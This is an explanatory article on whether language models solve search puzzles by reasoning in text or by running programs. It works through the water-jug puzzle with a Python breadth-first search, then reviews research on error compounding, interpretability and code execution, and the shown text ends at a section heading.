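# Whether Language Models Solve Search Problems by Writing Programs or by Reasoning in Text

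## Search problems and the ways a model can answer them

A search problem is a task of finding, among many candidates, an answer that satisfies fixed rules. Examples include river-crossing puzzles, sliding tiles, sudoku, logic grids, route planning and timetabling. Computer scientists have worked on such problems since the 1950s and have standard algorithms for them. A language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can solve them in two different ways. It can work towards the answer in its own text, roughly as a person does on paper, or it can write a short program and let a computer do the searching. Because both methods can produce the same answer, it is hard to tell which one a given model used and how good it is at either.

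Most of the vocabulary for search problems is older than language models. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Problem Solving using Search* define the general problem as finding a path from a start state to a goal state. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In a river-crossing puzzle, it records who is on which bank and where the boat is. The successor function lists every state one legal move away from a given state. Simon Fraser University's *Solving Problems by Searching* splits this function into the actions available in a state and a transition model, which gives the result of each action. The goal test checks whether a given state is a goal. The state space is the set of all states that legal moves can reach from the start. It is usually far too big to draw, so an algorithm builds it piece by piece during the search.

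Some search problems have unknowns and constraints instead of moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) uses the puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a different digit and the sum must hold. Eight letters and ten digits allow 1,814,400 assignments, and the one that works is 9567 + 1085 = 10652. The order in which the solver finds the digits doesn't matter, but the same algorithms apply if we treat giving the next letter a digit as a move.

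### Three litres, five litres, measure four

The task is to get exactly 4 litres of water into one jug, using a tap, a drain and two unmarked jugs with capacities of 3 and 5 litres. A state (x, y) gives the litres in the small jug and the large jug, and both start empty, at (0, 0). There are six possible moves: fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour either jug into the other until the source is empty or the target is full.

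The small jug can hold 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres and the large one 0 to 5, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 conceivable states. Only 16 are reachable, because every move leaves at least one jug full or empty, which rules out the eight states with 1 or 2 litres in the small jug and 1 to 4 in the large.

Breadth-first search (BFS) visits all states one move from the start, then all states two moves away, and so on, and ignores any state it has already seen. On the jugs it goes like this:

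| Moves made | States reached for the first time |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (0,0) |
| 1 | (3,0), (0,5) |
| 2 | (3,5), (0,3), (3,2) |
| 3 | (3,3), (0,2) |
| 4 | (1,5), (2,0) |
| 5 | (1,0), (2,5) |
| 6 | (0,1), (3,4) |

The state (3,4) passes the goal test. Tracing its path back to the start gives the solution: fill the large jug (0,5), pour into the small one (3,2), empty the small one (0,2), pour the 2 litres across (2,0), fill the large jug again (2,5), and top up the small jug, which takes 1 litre and leaves 4 (3,4). BFS had already checked every state reachable within five moves, so no shorter solution exists. It would reach the last two states, (3,1) and (0,4), at seven moves.

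This is easy to get wrong by hand. Utsho and colleagues print a solution for the same two jugs that stops at (2,5), one pour short, and say that the large jug now holds 4. A validator, a separate program that replays a proposed solution move by move, is meant to catch such mistakes.

Here is the same search in Python, a common programming language:

```python
from collections import deque

def next_states(state):
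    x, y = state              # litres in the 3-litre and the 5-litre jug
    a = min(x, 5 - y)         # what a pour from small to large moves
    b = min(y, 3 - x)         # what a pour from large to small moves
    return [(3, y), (x, 5), (0, y), (x, 0),
            (x - a, y + a), (x + b, y - b)]

def search(start):
    came_from = {start: None}         # every state seen, and its parent
    waiting = deque([start])          # states still to look at
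    while waiting:
        state = waiting.popleft()     # take the one that has waited longest
        if 4 in state:                # goal test
            path = []
            while state is not None:  # walk back to the start
                path.append(state)
                state = came_from[state]
            return path[::-1]
        for new in next_states(state):
            if new not in came_from:
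                came_from[new] = state
                waiting.append(new)
    return None                       # no solution exists

print(search((0, 0)))
```

The first function is the successor function, with one entry for each of the six moves. The second keeps a queue of states. It takes the oldest state off the front, tests it, and adds any new successors to the back, and this order alone makes the search breadth-first. When run, the program prints the start state and the six states above. The program specifies the rules, the start and the goal, but not the solution, so adapting it to measure 7 litres with jugs of 8 and 11 only requires changing a few numbers.

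This program has recorded 15 of the 16 states when it stops. *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (2025) gives a variant that tests each state when it first appears. The variant still guarantees a shortest path and would stop here after recording 14 states.

### Other algorithms, and bigger puzzles

Depth-first search follows one line of moves as far as it can and backs up only when it gets stuck. If it always takes the first move in the program's list that leads to a new state, it fills the small jug, fills the large one and then empties the small one. This takes three moves to reach (0,5), when one would be enough. The search then continues to a valid solution of eight moves, which is longer than necessary.

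For each waiting state, A* (pronounced "A-star") adds the number of moves made so far, g, to an estimate, h, of the number still needed, and it goes next to the state with the smallest g + h. If h never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* returns a shortest solution. A good h is not always available. In the jug problem, the number of litres missing would be a bad estimate, because (0,3) is 1 litre short and six moves from the goal, as far as two empty jugs are, while (2,0) is 2 litres short and only two moves away. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) traces BFS to Moore in 1959, A* to Hart and colleagues in 1968 and depth-first search to Tarjan in 1972, so worked examples of all three have had decades to appear in textbooks and on the web.

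The jug puzzle has very few states, whereas the 8-puzzle, with eight numbered tiles and a gap in a 3 × 3 frame, has 181,440 reachable states with 241,920 links between them. An ordinary computer can hold all of these, and *Full State-Space Visualisation of the 8-Puzzle* (Frank and Kawanishi, 2026), the source of the link count, draws the whole graph on screen for students. For A*, a decent estimate of the moves remaining is the sum, over all tiles, of the rows and columns between each tile and its home square. In test runs from the University of Minnesota Duluth, BFS found a shortest solution of 13 moves to one instance after visiting 3,416 states, while depth-first search returned a solution of 6,821 moves. On another instance, which needs 30 moves, BFS had to go through the entire space.

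BFS becomes impractical on larger puzzles, mostly because it needs too much memory. If every state leads to b new ones, then d levels hold b + b² + … + b^d states, according to Simon Fraser University's notes. With b = 3 and d = 20, that is more than five billion states.

Tower of Hanoi is large in a different way, because its solutions are long. With n disks there are 3^n states, since each disk sits on one of three pegs and the disks on a peg can stand in only one order, and the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Ten disks give 59,049 states, about a third as many as the 8-puzzle, but the solution takes 1,023 moves. Someone who knows the recursive method doesn't need to search for it. They move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. The difficulty is in writing out all the moves without a mistake. A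 problem can therefore be hard because its answer is difficult to find or because its answer is long to write out, and a model may be able to handle one kind of difficulty but not the other.

### What a model can do with the jugs

Recalling a solution from training data takes the least computation. The jug puzzle is famous enough to appear in the 1995 film *Die Hard with a Vengeance*, and a model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly been trained on the puzzle and its solution. It may instead have learned a general rule, which is to keep filling the large jug and pouring into the small one, emptying the small one whenever it is full. That rule produces the six moves without any search. Test designers try to prevent models from relying on recall. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) changed the rules of known puzzles so that no memorized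 solution would fit. For example, in its "taxed coin exchange", the coins must add up to a target at the least total tax, and whether the next coin must be odd or even depends on whether it is larger or smaller than the one before.

A model can also answer in a single pass. Language models write text in small units called tokens, running the network once for each token. If the question is "what is the least number of moves?" and the reply is only the token "6", any computation took place inside the network, with no intermediate steps written out. A reply that lists six states is a mixed case, because the network can use the (0,5) it has already written when it produces (3,2).

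A model can also search in text. Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and the trace can contain a real search. For example, a model might fill the small jug and pour it into the large one to reach (0,3), repeat this to reach (1,5), decide the route is getting long, and go back to start with the large jug. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) set out a notation for such searches that writes the current state, the goal, the goal checks and the backtracking as text. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* likens ordinary step-by-step prompting to a greedy search, in which the model always takes the step rated best by some estimate implicit in its weights. This is an analogy, and nobody has measured the estimate, but it describes a common kind of trace that never backtracks. Remembering, answering in one pass and searching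 in text are all direct reasoning, because no program runs.

A program in a model's reply may never have been run. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separate three "routes" that earlier comparisons had blurred. In the first, the model reasons in ordinary language and the prompt forbids code. In the second, the model writes a program and then works out in text what it would return, all in one uninterrupted output. In the third, a Python installation runs that same program. The program in the second route is only simulated. For the jug problem, a model would write something like the code above and then track the waiting list through fourteen rounds in text, where it could drop a state or get a subtraction wrong, so its answer would be only as reliable as its reasoning in text.

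A language model only produces text, so other software has to run any program it writes. This software, which *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls the harness, picks out the code, runs it and returns the result as text for the model to read. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes instructions explaining that the model may put Python in marked blocks, that results come back automatically, and that variables keep their values from one block to the next. For the jug problem, the model has to get the six moves and the goal test right, and the computer does the rest without arithmetic errors. The choice of algorithm still matters. When Borazjanizadeh and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for code without more specific instructions, it mostly wrote depth-first search for path-finding problems, where many of its answers were correct but fewer were optimal.

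A model can also write down only the problem and let an existing solver search for the answer. Z3, a free program from Microsoft Research, takes unknowns and constraints and either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or reports that none exist. For the jugs, the unknowns are the two water levels after each move. The constraints require that each pair of levels follow from the previous pair by one of the six kinds of move, and that the last pair include a 4. Z3 would report that no values fit with a limit of five moves, while exactly one set of values fits with a limit of six.

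PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, does a similar job for problems with moves. One file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes, and another gives the start and the goal. A program called a planner reads both files and searches for a plan. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes LLM+P as a method in which people supply the file of actions and the model only translates the start and the goal from plain language. Using a notation like this is not always clearly distinct from writing ordinary code. The Python installation that Tong and colleagues provided included PuLP, a library that passes optimisation problems to a solver, so a short program there could be little more than a list of constraints.

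Finally, people can write the search themselves and use the model as a part inside it. The best-known case is *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which tests this approach on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The program prompts GPT-4 to propose next steps from each partial solution, then to rate every result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It keeps the five best results at each level. On 100 fairly hard games, this solved 74 percent, against 4 percent when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Taking the best of 100 step-by-step attempts raised the 4 percent to only 49 percent. Yao and colleagues call their method breadth-first search, but it loses the guarantee of breadth-first search by keeping only five states per level, since the right state may be discarded.

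In the jug problem, such a loop would keep the list of states while the model proposed pours and judged them. A model that judged states by how many litres they were short of the goal would favour (3,3), which is 1 litre short but five moves from the goal, over (0,2), which is 2 litres short but only three moves away. Later variants divide the work between the model and the surrounding program differently. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) uses an external simulator to replay the moves and run the goal test. RAP, another system that *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes, also has the model predict the result of each move. A high score from any of these systems is a result of both the loop and the model.

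### What shows from outside

An observer may have up to four kinds of evidence: the answer, the reasoning trace, a program, and the tool log, which is the system's record of which code ran and what it returned.

| Method | Trace | Program | Tool log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling a solution or rule | Short or absent | None | Empty |
| Single pass | Absent | None | Empty |
| Searching in text | States, dead ends, steps back | None | Empty |
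| Simulated program | Code, then its values worked out line by line | In the text only | Empty |
| Executed program | Any length | Yes | The code and its output |
| Solver or planner | Translation of the puzzle | Constraints or PDDL files | The call and its result |
| Judge inside a written loop | Many short proposals and ratings | The loop, which people wrote | Many separate calls to the model |

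The answer column would be the same in every row because the jug problem has only one six-move solution, so every method that finds a shortest solution gives the same six states.

A jug puzzle in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) shows how little an answer can reveal about a model's method, even when the model works entirely in text. The paper follows one model through training on a series of tasks, with a program that checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Before this training, the model found the best route, which takes ten operations, but kept rechecking it until its output ran out and never gave an answer. After training on jugs, it found the same route, checked all ten states and answered correctly. After further training on other tasks, it gave the identical answer, but its trace had shrunk from 1,631 characters to 780 and no longer included the checking pass. Scoring only the answers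 would miss that the failed attempt contained a full solution and that the two successes came from different work. The text alone doesn't show whether the shorter trace reflects a more efficient search or a half-remembered route.

The tool log is better evidence than the trace of whether code ran at all. Without the log, a reader can mistake a program the model only simulated for one it executed. But the log does not show where the answer came from, because a model can work out (0,5), (3,2) and the rest in its trace and then run a program that only prints them.

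## How far a model can search without running code

When no program runs, the model has to produce every state of the search, either internally in a single pass or as text, and it can make an error at any step. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets m steps in a row right with probability p^m. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, so a model that is 99 percent accurate per move would finish without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time. Thirteen disks take 8,191 moves, and a model that errs once in ten thousand moves would finish without a mistake only about 44 percent of the time.

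Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The longest task that a model finishes with probability s has about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. With s at one half, that gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Largest Tower of Hanoi within that length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 69 | 6 disks (63 moves) |
| 0.999 | 693 | 9 disks (511 moves) |
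| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 12 disks (4,095 moves) |

A gain in step accuracy too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes. Such gains are hard to see in Tower of Hanoi because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors per move can solve puzzles with only about three more disks.

In a real search, m is also much larger than the length of the solution. The 8-puzzle instance on which BFS visited 3,416 states has a solution of 13 moves. If each step is correct with probability 0.999, a model that already knew the moves would write them all correctly about 99 times in 100, while a model that had to go through all 3,416 states in text would make no errors about 3 times in 100. The second figure underestimates the model's chance of solving the puzzle, since losing a state does no harm unless it lies on the way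 to the goal. Still, a shortcut that avoids the search helps a model working in text far more than it helps a computer.

### Errors that spread and errors that get repaired

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions to derive the formula, then tested whether they hold. They gave models a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99, then showed them one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

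The model's accuracy per step fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers edited its earlier answers in the conversation to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Even when the history contained no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as they added more mistakes. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. For models that show it, p^m is too high an estimate, because one error makes the next more likely.

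Models that write a reasoning trace before answering did not show the effect, and they completed many more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

Models also repair some of their errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted mistakes in models' worked maths and found that every model tested could recover from some of them within the same answer. The planted mistakes still lowered success rates by an average of 78 points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and about 42 points for larger ones.

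*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to the formula on different grounds. It argues that most tokens in a text follow almost automatically from grammar and context, and that errors cluster in a few key tokens whose number grows more slowly than the text. This argument is persuasive for an essay but less so for a list of Hanoi moves, which contains almost no filler, so the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the number of moves.

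Whether a model can repair an error also depends on where the error occurs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that if an output must match the target exactly, any wrong token is final, whereas under a looser standard the model fails only once it can no longer reach the target from what it has written. A puzzle answer must meet the strict standard, since a validator rejects the whole list of moves if one is illegal. The looser standard applies to the reasoning trace, so a model that gets the amount in a jug wrong there can correct the mistake and still give a perfect answer.

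Outside software can reduce the error rate much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, into single moves. For each move, the software collected answers from the model until one led by a set number of votes, and it discarded replies that seemed unreliable. The run finished without a mistake.

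Voting is effective because the chance that a wrong answer wins falls quickly as k rises. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, the votes are independent and all the wrong votes agree, a wrong answer wins a given vote with probability about (1/99)^k. A million-move run would then succeed about a third of the time with k = 3 and about 99 percent of the time with k = 4. But voting only removes random errors. If the model does not know which move to make, its wrong answers will outvote its right ones. In this setup, the software, rather than the model, also coordinates the run.

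### Not knowing the method, not following it, or running out of steps

*Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, gives three possible causes when accuracy collapses on larger puzzles. The model may fail to find an algorithm, it may fail to execute a known algorithm faithfully, or there may be too many steps. The formula p^m, where p is the probability of executing a step faithfully and m is the number of steps, accounts for only the last two.

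The paper treats puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi as reachability problems, which ask whether and how one can get from one point of a graph to another. These graphs are so regular that a simple rule can replace a general search. In Tower of Hanoi, one such rule is to move the smallest disk to the next peg on every odd move, always going round in the same direction, and to make the only legal move with another disk on every even move. The player doesn't need to plan or keep a list of visited states. The paper proves that small transformers (the network design behind nearly all leading language models) can express some of these simple rules more easily than general reachability algorithms. When models were given such rules as hints, their accuracy improved and the collapse came at larger sizes. This doesn't show whether the models had lacked an algorithm or had struggled to carry out a hard one,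 because an easier algorithm would help in either case.

A model can fail at a long puzzle because it hasn't learned the rules, rather than because of the length. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained two very small models, T5-small and GPT-2, to predict the next state in four puzzles. The better one solved 97 percent of held-out Block World puzzles, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and 81 percent of puzzles larger than any it had trained on. In Tower of Hanoi it solved only a one-disk puzzle, and neither model solved a single river crossing.

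The paper explains this partly by how much a model must check at each move and partly by compounding errors. The first explanation fits better. To check a move in Block World, a model need only look at the top of a stack, while in a river crossing it must check that the whole position is safe after every move. Errors had hardly any room to compound, because a two-disk Tower of Hanoi takes three moves and the paper's river crossings at the training sizes average fewer than four.

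*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) asked models about connections in graphs and increased the lookahead, the number of steps that a solver must look ahead to tell the right branch from a wrong one. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini stayed accurate at greater lookahead than ordinary models did, but then declined as well. To separate search from execution, the paper also used graphs without branches, where a model only has to follow a chain to its end. The models did much better on these but still failed on long chains, so the failures came partly from search and partly from execution. Running out of space for their output doesn't explain the decline, because the models tended to write less as the lookahead grew.

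Sinha and colleagues argue similarly that the models in the Apple researchers' puzzle experiments presumably had the right plan, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write each move and the resulting state on Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, so that errors in choosing a move can be distinguished from errors in updating the state.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports a far lower limit than GPT-5's 2,100 steps. On tasks where one wrong step ruins the answer, the accuracy of leading models collapsed beyond roughly 19 to 31 steps, and more training did not fix this. The paper attributes the collapse to how much a model has to keep track of, so both results can be right if the tasks differ in that respect. A limit stated in steps therefore means little without a description of what a step involves, since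 a running total is one number but a position in a puzzle may consist of dozens of facts.

Limited memory can also cause failures that better accuracy per step would not fix. A transformer can look back over everything it has written, so its memory grows with the text. A state space model has a memory of fixed size, so long outputs take less computation. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, prove that such models eventually fail on any task whose number of possible answers keeps growing with the size of the problem. A memory of b bits has 2^b settings, and once the model has read the question, what it writes depends only on the setting and on chance. If there are more correct answers than settings, the model must get some questions wrong. A single tool call doesn't help, and neither does a chain of thought, since the model writes it from the same fixed memory.

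A tool that the model can call without limit does help. Malach and colleagues prove that, with suitable training examples, a model with such a tool can handle problems of any length. In their experiments, a state space model called Mamba learned addition from numbers of up to five digits and then added numbers of 1,000 digits, though its progress on Tower of Hanoi was more modest. The tool in the addition task was an external memory that stored and returned digits, while the model did the adding. Results about "tool use" therefore don't always involve programs that search.

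### Small transformers that learn to search a graph

That theorem doesn't apply to transformers, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can do only a fixed number of rounds of computation, however large the graph. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) explains that, if a widely believed but unproven conjecture holds, transformers cannot solve reachability in general without written steps. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers with a scratchpad whose length grew with the number of edges had perfect accuracy on random graphs of 5 to 35 vertices.

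*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests what a transformer can learn in practice when the training data is as good as possible. Each problem lists the one-way links of a graph without loops, a start and a goal, and the model must name the next vertex on a path to the goal. With links 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, start 8 and goal 6, the answer is 3. The model has to look two steps ahead, because 8 links to both 3 and 4, and only the next link shows which one leads to 6.

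Performance depended heavily on the training data. Random graphs mostly contain problems with a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did badly on anything deeper. The researchers then generated a balanced set with every lookahead equally common and no shortcuts. A network of only six layers, trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices, became nearly perfect. When the training data stopped at a lookahead of 12, the model could still solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher.

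To find out what the network was doing, Saparov and colleagues next altered its attention weights (the numbers that govern how much each position draws on each other position) one at a time. They noted which changes damaged the answer and used them to reconstruct the computation for a given input. For every vertex at once, the network kept a set of the vertices reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. This differs from both BFS and depth-first search. If 3 was in the set for 1, and 5 was in the set for 3, the next layer could add 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer.

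Larger graphs were harder to learn, and networks with more parameters did not learn them more reliably. The paper does not fully explain this, but lack of capacity is an unlikely reason, since six narrow layers were enough to hold the algorithm for 41 vertices. Training seems to have difficulty finding the algorithm. Letting the model write intermediate steps, as in a written-out depth-first search, made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs were still difficult. The scratchpad study's perfect scores don't contradict this, since its graphs had at most 35 vertices.

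*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) supports the idea that discovery is the bottleneck. The researchers gave models star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long branches leave a centre, and asked which first vertex leads to a given endpoint. The models had to answer at once, and each trained on a single branch length, so it could not learn shorter branches first. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt.

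These scores are generous because a model passes a depth if it does detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches. Language models trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never got above chance, but models that had learned on depth five could solve some problems at all three. They could carry out the deeper search but couldn't discover how to do it from right and wrong answers alone. When the researchers instead let a model write out the steps back from the endpoint, it solved depth twenty, the greatest depth they tried, after only 20 training updates.

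Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates how many minutes a person would need for the maths problems that a model gets right half the time without writing out any reasoning. The human times come from Claude Opus 4.5, not from people, and a maths problem may involve little search, so the minutes don't measure how many steps ahead a model can search.

### Looking for BFS inside Llama

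Saparov's networks only searched graphs, whereas *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internals of an ordinary language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Its approach, AlgEval, is to write down candidate algorithms in advance, work out what signs each would leave inside the network, and look for them. The task was to navigate a graph, and the candidates included BFS and depth-first search.

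Eberle and colleagues used each layer's internal values to extract the order in which the model might be processing the vertices. That order matched neither algorithm. As the model processed the prompt, its attention shifted in a cascade towards the correct path, and over successive layers its representation of the goal moved gradually away from that of the competing vertex. The researchers describe something closer to a learned tendency to favour certain routes, and conclude that the model probably doesn't build an accurate map and search it step by step.

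This evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the negative finding doesn't rule out other kinds of search. Saparov's transformers would also have failed a test for breadth-first and depth-first search, although they were searching with an algorithm that people wouldn't use by hand. The gradual drift towards one route is therefore stronger evidence against search in Llama than the failure to match breadth-first or depth-first search.

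If little search happens inside the network, much of it must happen in the written steps. Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this by trying to predict later parts of a chain of thought from the model's internal values at earlier points. They found that the model planned precisely only a short way ahead. In tasks with several parts, they could predict the final answer from these values only after the model had written out the relevant step.

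### Which of several answers comes first

Researchers can also learn about a model's search without examining its internals. If a puzzle has several correct answers, the one a model gives may reveal the order in which it searches. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) built puzzles with two, four or six valid solutions, in which five entities must each take a different one of five values. They ran each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, the solution a model gave most often made up 58 to 72 percent of its valid answers, compared with about 26 percent expected if it had chosen uniformly at random.

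A smaller example shows what Hou and Tang were looking for. Ann can speak on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, Ben on Monday or Tuesday, and Cy only on Wednesday. A search that takes the names in order puts Ann on Monday, Ben on Tuesday and Cy on Wednesday. A search that starts with whoever has the fewest options puts Cy on Wednesday first, then Ben on Monday and Ann on Tuesday. Programs for constraint puzzles have used this fewest-candidates-first rule for decades because it exposes dead ends early.

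Hou and Tang fixed their predictions before generating any answers. On problems where the rules disagreed, the fewest-candidates-first rule matched 42 to 48 percent of the answers from their three main models, and the name-order rule matched 11 to 16 percent. Reversing the order in which the prompt declared the values raised the share of answers that matched the one predicted for the new order by 38 to 42 points, while reversing the order of the individual facts changed it by only 4 to 7. A real search would behave the same way, because it tries values in order but has to check every constraint wherever it appears.

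The models may also choose the entity with the fewest options simply because the prompt mentions it most often, since each fact in these puzzles rules out one value. Hou and Tang say that the rule describes the models' outputs, not the computation behind them. A mixture of eight search procedures accounts for only about half to three-quarters of the answers. These results are good evidence that the models' choices are orderly, but they don't show whether that order comes from search or habit.

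### Traces that record where each state came from

A model searching in a reasoning trace should have one advantage over a classical search algorithm, because it can consult everything it has tried so far, whereas a standard heuristic looks at one state at a time. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) tested whether models benefit from this, using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, trained on Block World, grid navigation, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. In one version, the model wrote out the whole search with all earlier steps in view. In the other, a program ran the search and used the same model only to score the options in the current state.

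The model with the full history did not reliably do better than the program-run search. The comparison slightly favored the program, which always computed the next state correctly, while the model writing its own search could make mistakes. But Kang and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to arithmetic. When a model abandons a route, its trace usually doesn't identify the earlier state it is returning to. In the jug puzzle, for example, "try filling the large jug instead" could apply to any of several states. They gave each step a pointer to the state it continues from. With the same searches and training, the models that wrote pointers solved more problems in fewer steps, and they also outperformed the program-run search.

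The pointer serves the same purpose as the `came_from` table in the Python program for the jugs. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) did something similar for logical proofs. They ran A\* on sets of facts and rules and turned its steps into sentences, each naming the facts it uses. They trained small Llama models to imitate these traces, then rewarded them for correct or efficient proofs.

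On one collection of logic problems, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model from almost zero to as high as 93.5 percent correct proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, scored 79.6 percent with examples in its prompt. Only the smaller model was trained specifically for these problems, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of training than for the effect of size. Rewarding only correct proofs gave the highest accuracy, while rewards based on A* gave shorter searches but somewhat lower accuracy. On a second collection with a larger search space, models trained on A* traces that used an imperfect estimate of the remaining distance were more accurate than those trained on traces that used a perfect one, possibly because a perfect estimate never leads into a dead end and so its traces contain no examples of getting out of one.

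### From small models to the frontier

Most of these studies use small or open models, because researchers can train them and read their internal values. They show that transformers can search without code, but the search is shallow when the model doesn't write out its steps. When it does, how well the search works depends heavily on training and on how the model records its progress. These findings don't all apply equally to the strongest models.

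The finding that models can search only a few steps ahead without writing them down generalizes best across models. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested models ranging from a tiny network to a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, which managed seven steps, only four more than the tiny network. Seven is a lower bound for GPT-5.4, because outsiders can't fine-tune it. Limits on the number of written steps generalize worst, because models from the same year ranged from fewer than four steps to more than 2,100 on a single task.

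Saparov's finding about size applies to networks that learn search from scratch by standard training, and the paper suggests that other training methods may be needed. Leading reasoning models have been trained with other methods, and Opedal's study, which Saparov co-authored, shows how much such training can change. Hou and Tang found the same ordering habit in models with 1.7 billion to about 120 billion parameters, which makes it plausible in larger ones, but they tested no closed models. Nobody outside a closed model's developer can use Eberle's method to check what happens inside the model when it searches.

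Recent models still differ widely on plain graph search. *GraphNIAH* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on large real-world graphs. OpenAI and Google both have stronger models than these. One task was to count the vertices reachable from a given vertex, which requires a complete search. GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.5 got every question wrong, and Gemini got 55 percent right. On multiple-choice questions about which vertex is reachable, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 68 percent and Qwen3.5 scored 72 percent. Adding a "none of these" option lowered their scores to 14 and 15 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing, while Gemini stayed at 97 percent.

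The two weaker models chose the new option in about 85 of 100 cases and wrote roughly half as much as before. They could apparently do part of the search but stopped early once this option was available. The BFS program for the jugs reports that no solution exists only after it has emptied its queue, whereas these models may give the same answer without finishing the search.

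## Experiments that compare reasoning in text with running a program

A model may solve more problems with code than without it because writing the method as a program makes the model more precise, or because the computer carries out the steps without slips. Comparing text with executed code can't separate these explanations, because it changes both how the method is written and what carries it out. Tong and colleagues could separate them because they tested plain text, simulated programs and executed programs. If code helped by making the model more precise, simulated programs would score higher than plain text. If it helped only because a computer ran it, scores would rise only when Python ran the program.

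The models answered 17.21 percent of questions correctly by reasoning in ordinary text, 17.37 percent by simulating their programs, and 48.84 percent when Python ran the same programs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between text and simulation runs from −0.30 to +0.61 percentage points, so writing programs without having Python run them improved accuracy by about half a point at most on this test.

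The test had 40 tasks and 1,113 problems, which six models each attempted three times. Because Python ran the very programs that the models had simulated, the outcomes can be paired. The paper reports how often only one of the two succeeded, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Python's answer right | Python's answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated answer right | 15.76% | 1.61% |
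| Simulated answer wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% |

The models wrote a correct program 48.84 percent of the time, but worked out its result correctly in only about a third of those cases. A model that steps through its own program could in principle do better than Python by noticing a bug and answering correctly anyway, but this rarely happened. When the program was wrong, the simulated answer was right about 3 percent of the time. Tong and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit on how often models repaired a bug, since a model may ignore its program and answer directly from the question.

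The paper also tests the notation separately, by having models translate programs back into prose and then giving a model the question with that prose. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, accuracy rose from 39 percent with the question alone to 52 percent with the translated program and 56.5 percent with ordinary reasoning. The paper finds no significant difference between the two kinds of prose. However, the translated programs did 6 to 13 points worse in a smaller run that varied the number of examples given to the translator, so this test is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

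### Which tasks and which models

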